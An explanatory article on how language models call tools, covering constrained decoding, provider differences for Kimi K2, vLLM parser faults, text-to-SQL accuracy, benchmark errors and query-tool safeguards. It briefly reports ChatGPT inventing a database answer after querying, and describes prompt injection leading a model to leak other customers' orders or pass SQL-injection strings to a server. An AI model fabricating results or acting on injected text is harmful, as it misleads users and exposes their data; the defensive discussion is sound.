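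Strict scoring makes the results look worse than they are. Across the four models, 62.5% of strict-mode outputs were wrong, but the error labels account for at most 57.2%. Some of the other failures must be smaller mistakes, such as leaving out a default size. GPT-OSS got only 37% of the dietary conflicts fully right, but it never accepted an unsafe order in strict mode. In most of the cases scored as wrong, it made the right decision but recorded some other detail incorrectly.

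OrderBench is also a small, invented test with one prompt, and none of the four models tested is a leading one today. Li left out a fifth model because it often ran out of output length and failed to produce valid JSON, so the test provides little evidence about truncation. A shop using a current frontier model should expect fewer errors than these, but it can't estimate how many from this test.

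### Does enforcing a format make answers worse?

Some researchers think that constrained decoding itself causes wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites work from 2024 which found that simple versions of the technique distort a model's choices, so the output has the right syntax but worse content. This happens because the mask filters one token at a time without accounting for how each choice affects later tokens.

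Suppose the shop offers delivery at "noon" or "evening_6pm", and a customer says she is home at noon and after nine at night. The model is equally likely to start with "noon" or "evening", and after "evening" it would write "_9pm" nine times out of ten. Out of 100 calls without a mask, 50 would request noon, 45 would request 9pm and five would request 6pm. If the shop discarded the 45 invalid calls, noon would make up 91% of the rest.

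With the mask, the model can still start with "evening" because one allowed value begins that way. The software then blocks "_9pm", which leaves only "_6pm". Half of all the calls now book a delivery for a time when she is out.

Geng and colleagues give a similar example with numbers. A model would answer a sum with "89,000", but the format doesn't allow the comma. When the mask blocks the comma, the model might continue with zeros and write "890000", which is ten times too large.

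A separate claim is that asking for a format such as JSON makes a model reason worse, even before any mask. Tam and colleagues reported this in 2024. Will Kurt, who works on constrained decoding at the company behind Outlines, replied that the drop came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran the same three kinds of task with Llama-3.1-8B, using Kurt's prompts:

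| Task | No constraint | Range across four engines |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 50.7% | 51.2–54.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 52.6% | 52.6–55.9% |
| School maths problems | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |

Constrained decoding did no harm here and may have helped a little. But the schema put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could work through the problem in free text first. A schema with only an answer field would not have allowed this. OpenAI also suggested a separate reasoning field in 2024.

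These results address the claim about constrained decoding better than the claim about JSON, because the experiment deals only with JSON answers. The same is true of OrderBench, where both prompts asked for JSON and enforcing it made no significant difference to the two strongest models. On this evidence, developers have little reason to avoid strict mode for fear of worse reasoning, as long as the model can think before it fills in the answer. A value missing from the schema is more likely to cause problems.

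### The same action through a differently shaped tool

How a developer divides actions into tools can matter more than enforcing the schema. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same 2,748 tasks with up to 32 versions of the tools. The tasks involve 168 functions for things like heating, calendars and car navigation.

In the original version, `set_thermostat` takes a zone, a mode and a temperature. Another version merges all thirteen heating functions into one tool, `execute`, and the model names the function in an argument called `operation`. A third splits `set_thermostat` by mode into `set_thermostat_mode_heat` and so on. In a fourth, the model opens a transaction, sends each argument in a separate call and then confirms. A program translates the calls in every version back into calls to the original functions, so the tasks and possible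 results stay the same.

Small changes, such as reordering the arguments or deleting the descriptions, moved the success rates of the nine open models by at most four percentage points. Merging each area's functions into a single tool lowered success by a median of 19 points, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 77% to 7%. The two closed models, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points depending on how the functions were presented, and did worst when they had to choose from the whole catalogue at once.

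Liu and colleagues then measured how many failures were due to form alone. They rescored the tasks with a program that ran a wrongly formed call whenever it could identify the intended original function. Qwen3-30B-A3B's success with the merged tools rose by 69 points, so form alone explained about three quarters of its failures. It mostly chose the right action but kept calling functions such as `set_thermostat` by their old names. The gain was 38 points for Qwen3-4B and 15 for Qwen2.5-14B.

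For the newest open models in the test (the two larger Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B), it was never more than two points. Gemma-4-12B still scored zero with the merged tools because it kept looping without completing an action.

Constrained decoding can fix this kind of failure. When the researchers forced the first call to fit the schema, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success with the merged tools rose from 7% to 74%, but Qwen3.5-4B's success fell by 12 points. For Qwen3-4B, adding one sentence to the prompt to explain how to use the merged tool raised success from 36% to 64%, about as much as the constraint did.

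A mask can't help when the schema is too loose. One merged schema put the arguments of all thirteen heating functions into a shared object without specifying which arguments belonged to which function. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 84% to 20% with this schema. A grammar built from it would allow a call to `set_thermostat` with another function's arguments.

Most of these results come from an artificial set of household and office tasks, so the effects may differ in size in a shop. They are still a reason to test `manage_order` carefully before replacing `get_order` and `cancel_order` with it.

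### Checking the call afterwards and trying again

An older alternative to constrained decoding, already in use by developers in 2023, is to validate the finished call and send any error back to the model. This works with any model and any schema. OpenAI still recommends a validation library, possibly with retries, where Structured Outputs isn't available.

Without the constraint, 7% of calls broke the schema in OpenAI's 2024 test. If each attempt is independent, about 0.03% (0.07³) would still be invalid after three attempts. Llama-3.1-8B broke the schema in 31.3% of cases in OrderBench, so the same calculation gives about 3%. The real figures are probably higher, because a model that gets the schema wrong once tends to get it wrong again. Each retry also adds a query and makes the customer wait.

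Error messages seem to help. With one set of merged tools, Qwen2.5-14B scored 13 points higher when the program rejected bad calls and let it retry than when the program guessed what the model meant. Qwen3.5-27B lost one point with fully merged tools in the main experiment, where it received error messages. It lost 67 points on tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, where the program silently dropped invalid calls. The tasks also differed, so the missing messages may explain only part of that gap.

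In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the check to narrow a long list of tools. Their program splits the list into groups, has the model try each group separately, and discards calls with an unknown name, wrong arguments or wrong types. The model then tries once more with only the tools that passed. With 20 tools, this raised a small Qwen2.5 model's average score on two benchmarks from 29.5% to 54.6%. With the original, shorter lists, the gain was under five points. The method can take seven queries for one request, which is a lot for a shop chat.

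The main advantage of checking afterwards is that the program can test things a schema can't express, such as whether an order has shipped or a dish contains peanuts. Li recommends using strict output to get the form right, then checking the order against the menu and the safety rules. If that check fails, the program should run nothing and have the model ask the customer, instead of repairing the order itself.

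The wording of the error also matters. If the shop's program repeated the request until a call passed, the customer with the lamp and the chair would get "full" 75% of the time and "store_credit" 25% of the time, as with the mask. An error that only lists the two allowed values may make the model more likely to pick one of them. The shop's message should also tell the model not to choose for the customer if she wants anything else, and to explain to her that the chat can only cancel whole orders.

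## Kimi K2: one model, different tool-call reliability on different servers

Strict mode is a feature of the server that runs a model, and another server may not have it. Developers who use a closed model seldom notice this, because the company that trained the model usually runs the server too. The Kimi K2 models are open. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so any company with enough hardware can run the models and sell access to them. A shop that picks the cheapest of these providers would probably expect the same tool calls it would get from Moonshot.

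In September 2025, Moonshot launched K2 Vendor Verifier, a public test that compares other companies' Kimi K2 services with its own. Moonshot explained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and that customers had no easy way to check.

### How the test scores a provider

The test sends every provider the same 4,000 requests, each with a conversation and a list of tools. The responses from Moonshot's own service are the answer key. In a sample request from EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents a version of the test, the user chats about wallpaper, poetry and enlightenment, and the model has tools for searching and for reading web pages. Moonshot's service called neither tool, so the correct response under the answer key is to make no call.

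At first Moonshot compared only totals, such as the number of tool calls and schema errors, and turned the distance between a provider's totals and its own into a similarity score. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a summary that looks machine-written, lists scores from 99.26% for Moonshot's own Turbo service down to 48.93% for a provider named AtlasCloud. This method is flawed because a provider could make the right number of calls on entirely the wrong requests and still score well.

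Moonshot later adopted two better measures. The first uses three counts. TP is the number of requests where both the provider and Moonshot called a tool, FP is the number where only the provider did, and FN is the number where only Moonshot did.

```
precision       = TP / (TP + FP)
recall          = TP / (TP + FN)
F1              = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
schema accuracy = schema-valid calls / all calls
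```

F1 measures how closely the provider's decisions to call a tool match Moonshot's. Schema accuracy covers only the calls the provider made. These results for K2-0905, the September 2025 version of the model, come from Moonshot's project page, *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The first two rows are open-source programs for serving models, and the others are companies.

| Server | Calls | Schema-valid | Schema accuracy |
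|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.1% |
| Volc | 1,330 | 969 | 72.9% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 901 | 72.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,277 | 925 | 72.4% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100.0% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |

Groq and Nebius had the best schema accuracy here but made the fewest tool calls. The precision and recall published for vLLM imply that Moonshot's reference run called a tool on 1,274 requests. Groq's F1 against that run was 69.5%, which works out to about 805 requests where both called a tool, 237 where only Groq did and 469 where only Moonshot did. Nebius's F1 was 50.6%, and it missed roughly six in ten of Moonshot's calls.

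Groq's perfect schema accuracy has two possible explanations. In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, Groq said it was working on constrained decoding, which would make the calls valid. Meanwhile, it had changed its software to return an error whenever the model tried and failed to call a tool. Those failures might then not be counted as calls, which would also fit Groq's low total.

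When Moonshot reran its own service, the F1 averaged 84%, with a low of 82.7%, because the model's output is partly random, so no provider should expect 100%. If both runs make 1,274 calls, an F1 of 84% means they disagree on about 400 of the 4,000 requests. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 80% for this model. For the later K2 Thinking, EvalScope gives the threshold as roughly 73%.

### Why vLLM lost most of the calls

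vLLM's figures in the table date from after a long repair. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a debugging report from October 2025, starts with a much worse result. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 calls on the test without a single schema error. The same model on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid, about 17% of what the engineer expected.

Before the repair, the server completed 3,997 of the 4,000 requests, the same number as after it, and 3,705 of those ended as ordinary replies. A developer who monitored only failed requests would have seen nothing wrong, and might have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at deciding when to call a tool.

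The faults were in two pieces of software around the model, the chat template and the tool-call parser. A caller sends a list of messages and tools, but the model's input is a single sequence of tokens. The chat template, usually published with the weights, joins the messages into one text and inserts the markers that the model learned in training, such as those showing who is speaking. The model writes its tool call as text between markers, and the parser extracts the name and arguments and puts them into the fields the caller reads.

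To find the first fault, the engineer applied the chat template by hand and sent the finished text to vLLM through a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, though the weights were the same. vLLM hadn't been passing on `add_generation_prompt`, the template parameter that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes only the parameters that the template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all. Without the marker, the text ended after the customer's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of beginning a reply.

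Moonshot fixed this by declaring the parameter explicitly in the model's published files. The engineer also submitted a change to vLLM to make it pass the standard parameters to templates that have a catch-all.

The second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. When a model calls `get_order` without writing anything to the customer, the text of its message is empty. vLLM converted that empty text into a list containing an empty text item. Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the model's input as literal code, `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, just before the earlier call. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

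The third fault made vLLM throw away calls that the model had written. Kimi K2 puts the tool's name inside the call's ID, as in `functions.cancel_order:0`, and vLLM extracted it with code equivalent to this:

```python
name = function_id.split('.')[1].split(':')[0]
```

The code split the ID at the dot, took the second piece, and removed everything from the colon onward, leaving `cancel_order`. But the model sometimes wrote only `cancel_order:0`. Without a dot there was no second piece, so the code raised an error and vLLM discarded the call, even if its arguments were correct.

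Moonshot's engineers said the model tends to do this when the conversation contains IDs from another system, because it imitates them. A shop that switched from OpenAI to Kimi K2 and kept its old conversations, with IDs like `call_7f3a`, might cause this problem. Moonshot's service renames all earlier IDs before passing them to the model, and Moonshot recommended that other providers do the same. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser for vLLM, and found that fixing the template had already made the odd IDs much rarer.

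After the repairs, the model made 1,325 calls on vLLM, of which 1,007 were valid according to the report's table and Moonshot's page. The report's text gives 971. The model's F1 was 83.6%, nearly the same as Moonshot's agreement with itself.

Schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76% as the number of calls vLLM produced rose from 248 to 1,325. Judged on schema accuracy alone, a provider would look better with the broken template. The shop would still prefer to have the 1,007 valid calls, provided its own program rejects the other 318.

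Some of those 318 were calls to tools the current request hadn't declared, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding, using a component called the Enforcer. vLLM had no equivalent for Kimi K2 at the time. SGLang and four of the companies in the table have schema accuracy similar to vLLM's, so they may have lacked one too.

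### Moonshot as both competitor and judge

Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2, so it competes with every provider it rates poorly. When it announced the results for K2 Thinking, it also recommended its own service, which it said greatly improved tool calling.

The faults in vLLM were real, and an engineer outside Moonshot found them by running the test. But Moonshot had to change its own published files to fix the first two. A provider that installed the original files unchanged could have lost most of its calls and appeared near the bottom of Moonshot's table. It isn't known whether this happened to any of the listed companies.

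Moonshot's service has had faults too. In *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer of the coding tool Kilocode reported that the service rejected any tool with a true-or-false argument, although JSON Schema allows such arguments. In the thread *Kimi K2 Has internal-provider related bugs*, Moonshot said it had adjusted its service after a complaint. The problem apparently involved message content sent as a list, much like vLLM's second fault. EvalScope also has to repair malformed JSON in a few earlier tool calls in the test's conversations.

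F1 measures whether a provider calls tools when Moonshot's service does, not whether calling them is the right decision, so Moonshot's service would be a questionable standard even if it ran without faults. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I still cancel A-1042?" and Moonshot's service calls `cancel_order`. If another provider's server correctly explains the cancellation rules instead, the test records a missed call. Schema accuracy, like strict mode, doesn't show whether the argument values are right.

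The test is therefore best at detecting a server that behaves differently from Moonshot's. Nebius's F1 of 50% is far below what randomness alone would produce, so something in its setup differed from Moonshot's. The test can't distinguish a provider at 82% from one at 84%.

### The same trouble with other models

Pairing a capable model with the wrong software can make it look unable to call functions. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder on vLLM with the parser that vLLM's documentation lists for Qwen2.5 models, and the parser recognised no calls from any size of the model. With a matching parser and template, the paper reports 196 parsed calls on 200 questions from the Berkeley leaderboard.

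Serving programs also handle identical requests differently. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), SGLang's version of one request to Llama-3.1-8B was 364 tokens longer than the other programs' versions. Another program, llama.cpp, couldn't parse that model's calls in 34 of 85 pilot requests.

Streaming, in which the server sends a reply piece by piece, causes further errors. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how existing parsers could produce invalid calls when one piece contained more than one token, and says the models' developers sent corrected parsers to vLLM. *FailureAtlas* (2026) documents a fault in a proxy, a program that relays replies between server and caller. The proxy reset the number that distinguishes simultaneous calls, so two requests to cancel orders would reach the shop as one call with both sets of arguments run together. `json.loads`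 would reject the result, and the error would appear to be the model's.

The model may not be the cause of a missing call either. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, a provider's account of launching Kimi K2.5, describes a gateway that returned a success code and an empty body when it was overloaded. Callers didn't retry because nothing seemed to have failed. Li, He and colleagues found empty responses marked as successful at other providers too, in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). They argue that a hosted model is a combination of model, provider, settings and date. Several of them work for a company whose service chooses between providers, and they didn't measure tool-call accuracy. The faults in vLLM support their point, though.

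### What has changed since

Moonshot has since released a broader version of the test with Kimi K2.6. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it traced many complaints about K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, which control the randomness of the output. The new version checks those settings first, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. Moonshot now gives providers early access to models and plans a public leaderboard. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a small company is unlikely to repeat it.

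It's hard to tell how much individual providers improved, because Moonshot changed the measure. AtlasCloud ranked last on the old similarity score but later made 1,277 tool calls, almost the same number as the reference, which suggests that it fixed something.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, checks whether each tool call in its live traffic parses, names a declared tool and fits the schema. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reported that providers of the same model differed both in how often it called tools and in how accurate the calls were. He didn't believe any of them had deliberately reduced quality. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, saw no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone (storing the weights with less precision to save money), though customers often suspect it. Oliva blamed parsers more often.

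OpenRouter began moving requests that include tools away from providers with unusually poor results. Oliva reports that the error rate for two models, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, fell from about 8% to closer to 1%. These are the company's figures for its own product and cover only about two days, but the models stayed the same while the errors fell.

OpenRouter recalculates its ratings about every five minutes, so a shop's requests may go to a different server even if the shop changes nothing. The shop can select a single provider in its settings and run its 100 saved messages through that provider. If a call goes missing, it may still be in the raw text the model wrote, so the shop's developers should check that text before they rewrite the tool description.

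## Database queries written by models: valid, wrong and harmful

A schema can check `order_id` and `refund` separately, but it can check very little when a tool takes a whole database query as one piece of text. Suppose the shop gives its managers a chat with a tool called `run_query`, so that they can ask which lamps sold best. The model writes the query in SQL, the language most databases use. The schema requires only that the argument `sql` be a string, so it would accept "Hello" or a command that deletes every order.

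### Willison's SQLite tool

Simon Willison had built a tool like this before OpenAI released function calling. He develops Datasette, an open-source program for exploring and publishing data in SQLite, a small and very common database. In the June 2023 discussion that Latent Space published, he said that a description asking for a query in SQLite syntax worked amazingly well because the model could already write it. He estimated that the necessary instructions took five or six tokens. He suspected that developers would eventually give a model two or three powerful functions instead of many small ones.

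Willison's own description was longer, and he had printed it in full three months earlier in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (2023). In it, he tells ChatGPT how to list the tables and look up their columns. He also repeats that PRAGMA statements, a group of SQLite commands that Datasette blocks, won't work, because ChatGPT had kept trying to use one. He later suspected that ChatGPT wasn't re-reading the description while he edited it, so the repetition was probably unnecessary.

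A worse problem was that, a couple of times, ChatGPT queried the database and then made up its answer anyway. Willison suspected that it silently cut long results to fit its input limit and invented the missing part. He called this "an extremely serious problem" for a tool that queries databases.

Models have improved a lot since then. Willison says in *Datasette Agent*, his 2026 announcement of a chat assistant for Datasette, that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap and fast model, "has no trouble writing SQLite queries". That is one developer's impression of his own product, and a query that looks fine can still give the wrong answer.

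### One question, four queries

Suppose the shop's database has these two tables:

| `orders.id` | `customer_id` | `total` |
|---|---|---|
| A-1042 | 7 | 48.00 |
| A-1050 | 7 | 20.00 |

| `order_items.order_id` | `product` | `quantity` |
|---|---|---|
| A-1042 | lamp | 1 |
| A-1042 | chair | 1 |
| A-1050 | rug | 1 |

A manager asks how many articles customer 7 has bought and how much she has paid. The right answer is three articles and 68 euros. The model's first query leaves out a bracket:

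```sql
SELECT SUM(i.quantity), SUM(o.total
FROM orders o JOIN order_items i ON i.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.customer_id = 7;
```

SQLite replies `near "FROM": syntax error`. The caller passes this on, and the model closes the bracket but now uses a column that doesn't exist:

```sql
SELECT SUM(i.quantity), SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o JOIN order_items i ON i.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.customer_id = 7;
```

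This parses, but SQLite replies `no such column: o.amount`. The model looks up the columns and corrects the name:

```sql
SELECT SUM(i.quantity), SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o JOIN order_items i ON i.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.customer_id = 7;
```

The query runs and returns 3 and 116. `JOIN` pairs every item with its order, so the 48 euros for A-1042 appear once beside the lamp and again beside the chair. The sum is 48 + 48 + 20. A correct query adds up the items and the payments separately:

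```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT SUM(i.quantity)
   FROM order_items i JOIN orders o ON o.id = i.order_id
   WHERE o.customer_id = 7) AS articles,
  (SELECT SUM(total)
   FROM orders
   WHERE customer_id = 7) AS paid;
```

Writing `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)` in the third query gives 68 here, but it adds each different total only once. If both orders had cost 48 euros, it would give 48 instead of 96.

Error messages helped with the first two queries because the database had detected the fault. The first message gave the location. The second gave the bad name but not the right one, so a model without the list of columns may guess again. Willison (2026) describes this happening in Datasette Agent. He asked Claude Fable 5 to evaluate and improve the agent's instructions, and Fable 5 chose to test them on two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and nano. The instructions listed only the table names and advised against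 looking up a table if the model already had the information. The small models guessed column names such as `first_name` and got into loops of errors and retries. Fable 5 suggested including the column names or softening the advice against lookups.

The third query produces no error message, so the model has nothing to repair. Retrying has made things worse for the manager, who would have noticed an error but may well believe the figure of 116 euros. Datasette Agent has a "View SQL query" button, which helps people who can read SQL and remember to look. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) describes a system that writes up to 32 candidate queries per question, repairs failed ones and selects an answer. Comparing candidates could expose a mistake in a few of them, but not one that most of them share.

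### How often queries run, and how often they are right

*SQL-RewriteBench* (2026) measured visible and silent failures for three models. In each of its 180 cases, the model has to rewrite an existing query without changing the result, preferably so that it runs faster.

| Model | Did not run | Ran, wrong result | Ran, right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 7 | 171 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 9 | 44 | 127 |
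| Kimi-K2.5 | 72 | 11 | 97 |

Kimi-K2.5 looks the least reliable, but most of its failures were easy to detect. Of the 72 queries that didn't run, 59 weren't valid SQL, and 48 of those contained an ellipsis or placeholder text where part of the query should have been. The other 13 reached the database and failed there, mostly because of unknown or ambiguous names.

DeepSeek-V4 apparently made no syntax errors. Seven of its nine failures came from names or grouping that the database rejected, and the other two queries took too long. But about a quarter of the queries that ran gave the wrong result. Of those 44 results, 37 had the right number of rows but the wrong contents, so checking the row count would have missed them.

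Turning an English question into a query differs from rewriting an existing query because the model also has to work out which tables and columns matter. The usual test runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. BIRD is one of the most widely used sets of questions for this, and several newer tests build on it.

Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *BIRD-Persona*, tested nine models on 1,534 tasks with several versions of each question. The industry analyst AIMultiple tested 83 models, including some of the newest. *DRL* (2026), a paper about a software layer between the model and a company's database, used 1,000 questions.

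| Test | Model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIMultiple | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% |
| AIMultiple | Claude Fable 5.2 | 86.4% |
| AIMultiple | Gemini 4 Argon | 78.6% |
| Hill and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% |
| Hill and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 72.1% |
| Hill and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 69.0% |
| *DRL* | GPT-4o | 52.9% |

The tests differ, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from newer models. AIMultiple also scores only the questions for which a model chose the right database. This left 506 questions for Opus 5.5 and 518 for Gemini 4 Argon, and the two sets weren't identical. Opus 5.5 ran inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, while the other two models ran through OpenRouter.

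*DRL* breaks down 471 failures by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Only 47 involved an invalid column. The largest group, 254, had errors in meaning, such as wrong joins or filters that removed too much, and the next largest returned the wrong columns. An earlier count had found no invalid columns because the test program could only report zero. GPT-4o got 81% of simple lookups right but only 21.6% of the questions that required sorting.

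In an experiment by Hill and colleagues, the wording of the question affected accuracy more than the choice of model. They rewrote every question in everyday business language and again in technical language that names the tables, columns and exact conditions. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 56.1% for the business version and 88.9% for the technical one. The best and worst models were 14 points apart.

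Technical questions specify details that the model would otherwise have to work out. "Add up `orders.total` for `customer_id` 7" specifies where payments are stored and that no join is needed, while "How much has customer 7 paid?" leaves the model to work out both. The shop's managers will ask the less technical kind of question, because asking the technical kind takes nearly enough knowledge to write the SQL. Giving the models richer descriptions of the database, with statistics and sample values, made no consistent difference.

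Models still struggle with complicated questions. In the same experiment, accuracy fell from 75.4% for the structurally simplest queries to 46.8% for the most complex. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline on a real database of 25 tables and 304 columns. Claude Opus 4.6 returned exactly the right objects for 97% of simple questions, 44% of medium ones and 59% of hard ones. With 110 questions in total, the higher score on hard questions than on medium ones may be chance. Having the model correct its own queries consistently reduced execution errors, which fits the pattern in the shop's example.

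A model may also answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) had each model translate ten BIRD questions into SQL 50 times. On one question, most of the eleven models were always or nearly always right, but one was right only half the time. A manager who runs a report every Monday could get a different figure just because the model wrote a different query. Reusing a saved query that someone has checked avoids this.

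All these figures are for SQL. Models can write it from a short instruction like Willison's because it is common in their training data. Each database system also has its own SQL functions, and *Spider 2.0* (2024), a test based on real companies' databases, lists their misuse as a separate type of error. *MongoBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a query will do in MongoDB, which doesn't use SQL. The SQL figures may not apply to a shop that queries a graph database in a language such as Cypher.

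### Errors in the answer keys

Many of the reference queries are themselves wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 263 of 498 examples from a subset of BIRD (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0 examples that had public answers in the version examined (62.8%). A program based on OpenAI's o3 flagged suspicious cases, and human experts checked them and looked for similar ones.

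Some of the faults in the reference queries are ones a model would make. In four Spider 2.0 examples, a join or similar operation repeats rows and the reference query doesn't remove the duplicates. One of BIRD's databases can hold several budget entries for a single event, but some reference queries don't add them together. Another Spider 2.0 query swaps latitude and longitude when searching for weather near a given point, so it runs without error but searches the wrong place.

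Other faults are in the questions. BIRD's notes equate "grades 1 through 12" with K-12, which includes kindergarten. A question about a Formula 1 race doesn't specify whether to give the driver's name or number. In seven Spider 2.0 examples, a model could pass only by removing quotation marks from its output, a requirement that wasn't in the question.

Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 randomly chosen BIRD examples and reran 16 systems that write SQL. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%. It lost points on two questions after the correction because its queries left out a `DISTINCT` that was also missing from the original answer key. On average, systems moved five places. These changes show that the original ranking isn't reliable, though 100 examples are too few to establish a new one.

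The errors can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is. They may also affect the experiment by Hill and colleagues, whose tasks derive from BIRD. The technical questions in that experiment spell out what the reference query does, so a model that follows them closely can match a reference query that is wrong. The human score on BIRD's hidden test questions is 92.96%. If those questions have similar faults, that score partly measures how often people make the same assumptions as whoever wrote the reference queries.

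Carelessness does not explain all of this. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), Spider 2.0 first supplied one reference query per task, and its maintainers later discovered that many tasks allow several valid queries with different correct results. They have been updating the scoring since, and they revised the reference queries in October 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues examined. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), built on the newer LiveSQLBench collection, instead counts a query as correct if it passes every test program for its task, so different answers can be correct if the tests accept them.

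A score of 75% or 88% on someone else's database is only a rough guide for the shop. The shop could write 30 questions its managers ask, have someone who knows the data work out the answers, and test the model on those questions. At least one customer in the test data should have an order with two items, or the double-counting query will pass.

### When a server trusts a string

So far the queries have only read data. The same tool can also change it, and a tool server can be unsafe even if the model is never supposed to write SQL. Say the shop adds a tool that looks up a customer by name. The model supplies the name and the server puts it into a query. There are two ways to do this in Python:

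```python
# unsafe: the name becomes part of the command
db.execute(f"SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = '{name}'")

# safe: the database receives the name separately, as a value
db.execute("SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The unsafe line works for most names but fails for a customer named O'Brien. The apostrophe ends the quoted text, so the database tries to parse the rest of the name as SQL. Here that only causes an error, but an attacker could enter text that runs as a working command. This is SQL injection, a flaw web developers have known about for decades. The safe line, called a parameterised query, prevents the problem because the database never treats the name as code.

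Attackers can also reach this flaw through a language model. Their text might come from a customer's message or from a seller's note that the model has read, as in the shop's earlier prompt injection example. The arguments are schema-valid either way because a name can be any string, so the server has to guard against the attack.

Security companies found similar flaws in the sample tool servers that Anthropic published to show developers how MCP works. In June 2025, Trend Micro reported that the SQLite server was open to SQL injection because it put input text directly into its SQL commands. Anthropic had already archived the server and didn't plan to fix it, but developers had copied it thousands of times. Anyone still using a copy can fix the flaw by passing values as query parameters.

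Datadog described a different flaw in the Postgres server that year. The server was meant to allow only reads, so it ran each query in a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses changes. But it accepted several statements in one string, and the read-only protection didn't cover all of them. A server can fix this by accepting only one statement per call. It should also log in with an account that has no write permission, so that the limit doesn't depend on what the string contains.

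In January 2026, Cyata published three flaws in the server for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. One was argument injection, in which text the server passed to Git's command line could be treated as an option and change what the command did. The other two let calls reach folders outside the one the developer had chosen. Anthropic fixed the flaws by rejecting values that look like options, checking the folders and removing one of the tools.

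Parameterised queries keep values separate from the command, so they don't help with `run_query`, whose only argument is supposed to be code. The shop instead has to limit what that code can do once the database receives it.

### What each safeguard costs

Developers have four main ways to limit a query tool, and they can combine them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
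| Read-only account | Changes to the data | Managers can't correct a record through the chat |
| Row and time limits | Enormous results and runaway queries | Large exports and heavy reports have to run elsewhere |
| Narrow functions with typed arguments | Any query the developer didn't plan | Every new kind of question needs new code |
| Preview before writing | Changes that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Nothing can write while nobody is there to approve it |

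A read-only account is cheap to set up. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create one like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, order_items TO shop_reader;
ALTER ROLE shop_reader SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The account can read two tables and has no permission to change them, whatever the model writes. This is safer than having the server check that a query begins with `SELECT`, because in PostgreSQL a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. The last line sets a default limit of five seconds per query. A session can change that limit, so the shop's program should also cancel slow queries from outside the session.

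Read-only access can still do harm. The managers may be entitled to see every order, but a customer isn't, and a prompt injection could make the model reveal another customer's orders. The shop would need to restrict which rows the customer chat can read, as well as which tables, using the customer number from its login system and not one the model supplies. A read-only account also doesn't prevent wrong answers, since the query that returned 116 euros only reads data.

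Time limits matter even for good models. In *SQL-RewriteBench*, 121 of GPT-5.5's 171 correct rewrites ran slower than the queries they replaced. Row limits need more care, because a model that receives the first 100 rows of 5,000 may add them up and report the sum as the total. If Willison's theory about ChatGPT was right, the model may also invent the missing rows. The program should therefore tell the model when a result is incomplete. Datasette Agent now shows the user the table even when the model has received only part of it.

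A narrow function removes most of the model's chances to make a mistake. The shop could declare `customer_summary(customer_id)`, and a programmer could write the correct fourth query behind it and test it once. The model then supplies only the customer ID, 7. It might still supply the wrong ID, but it can't double-count. This suits the customer chat, where people ask the same few things. It suits the managers less well, because their chat was meant to save them from waiting for a programmer.

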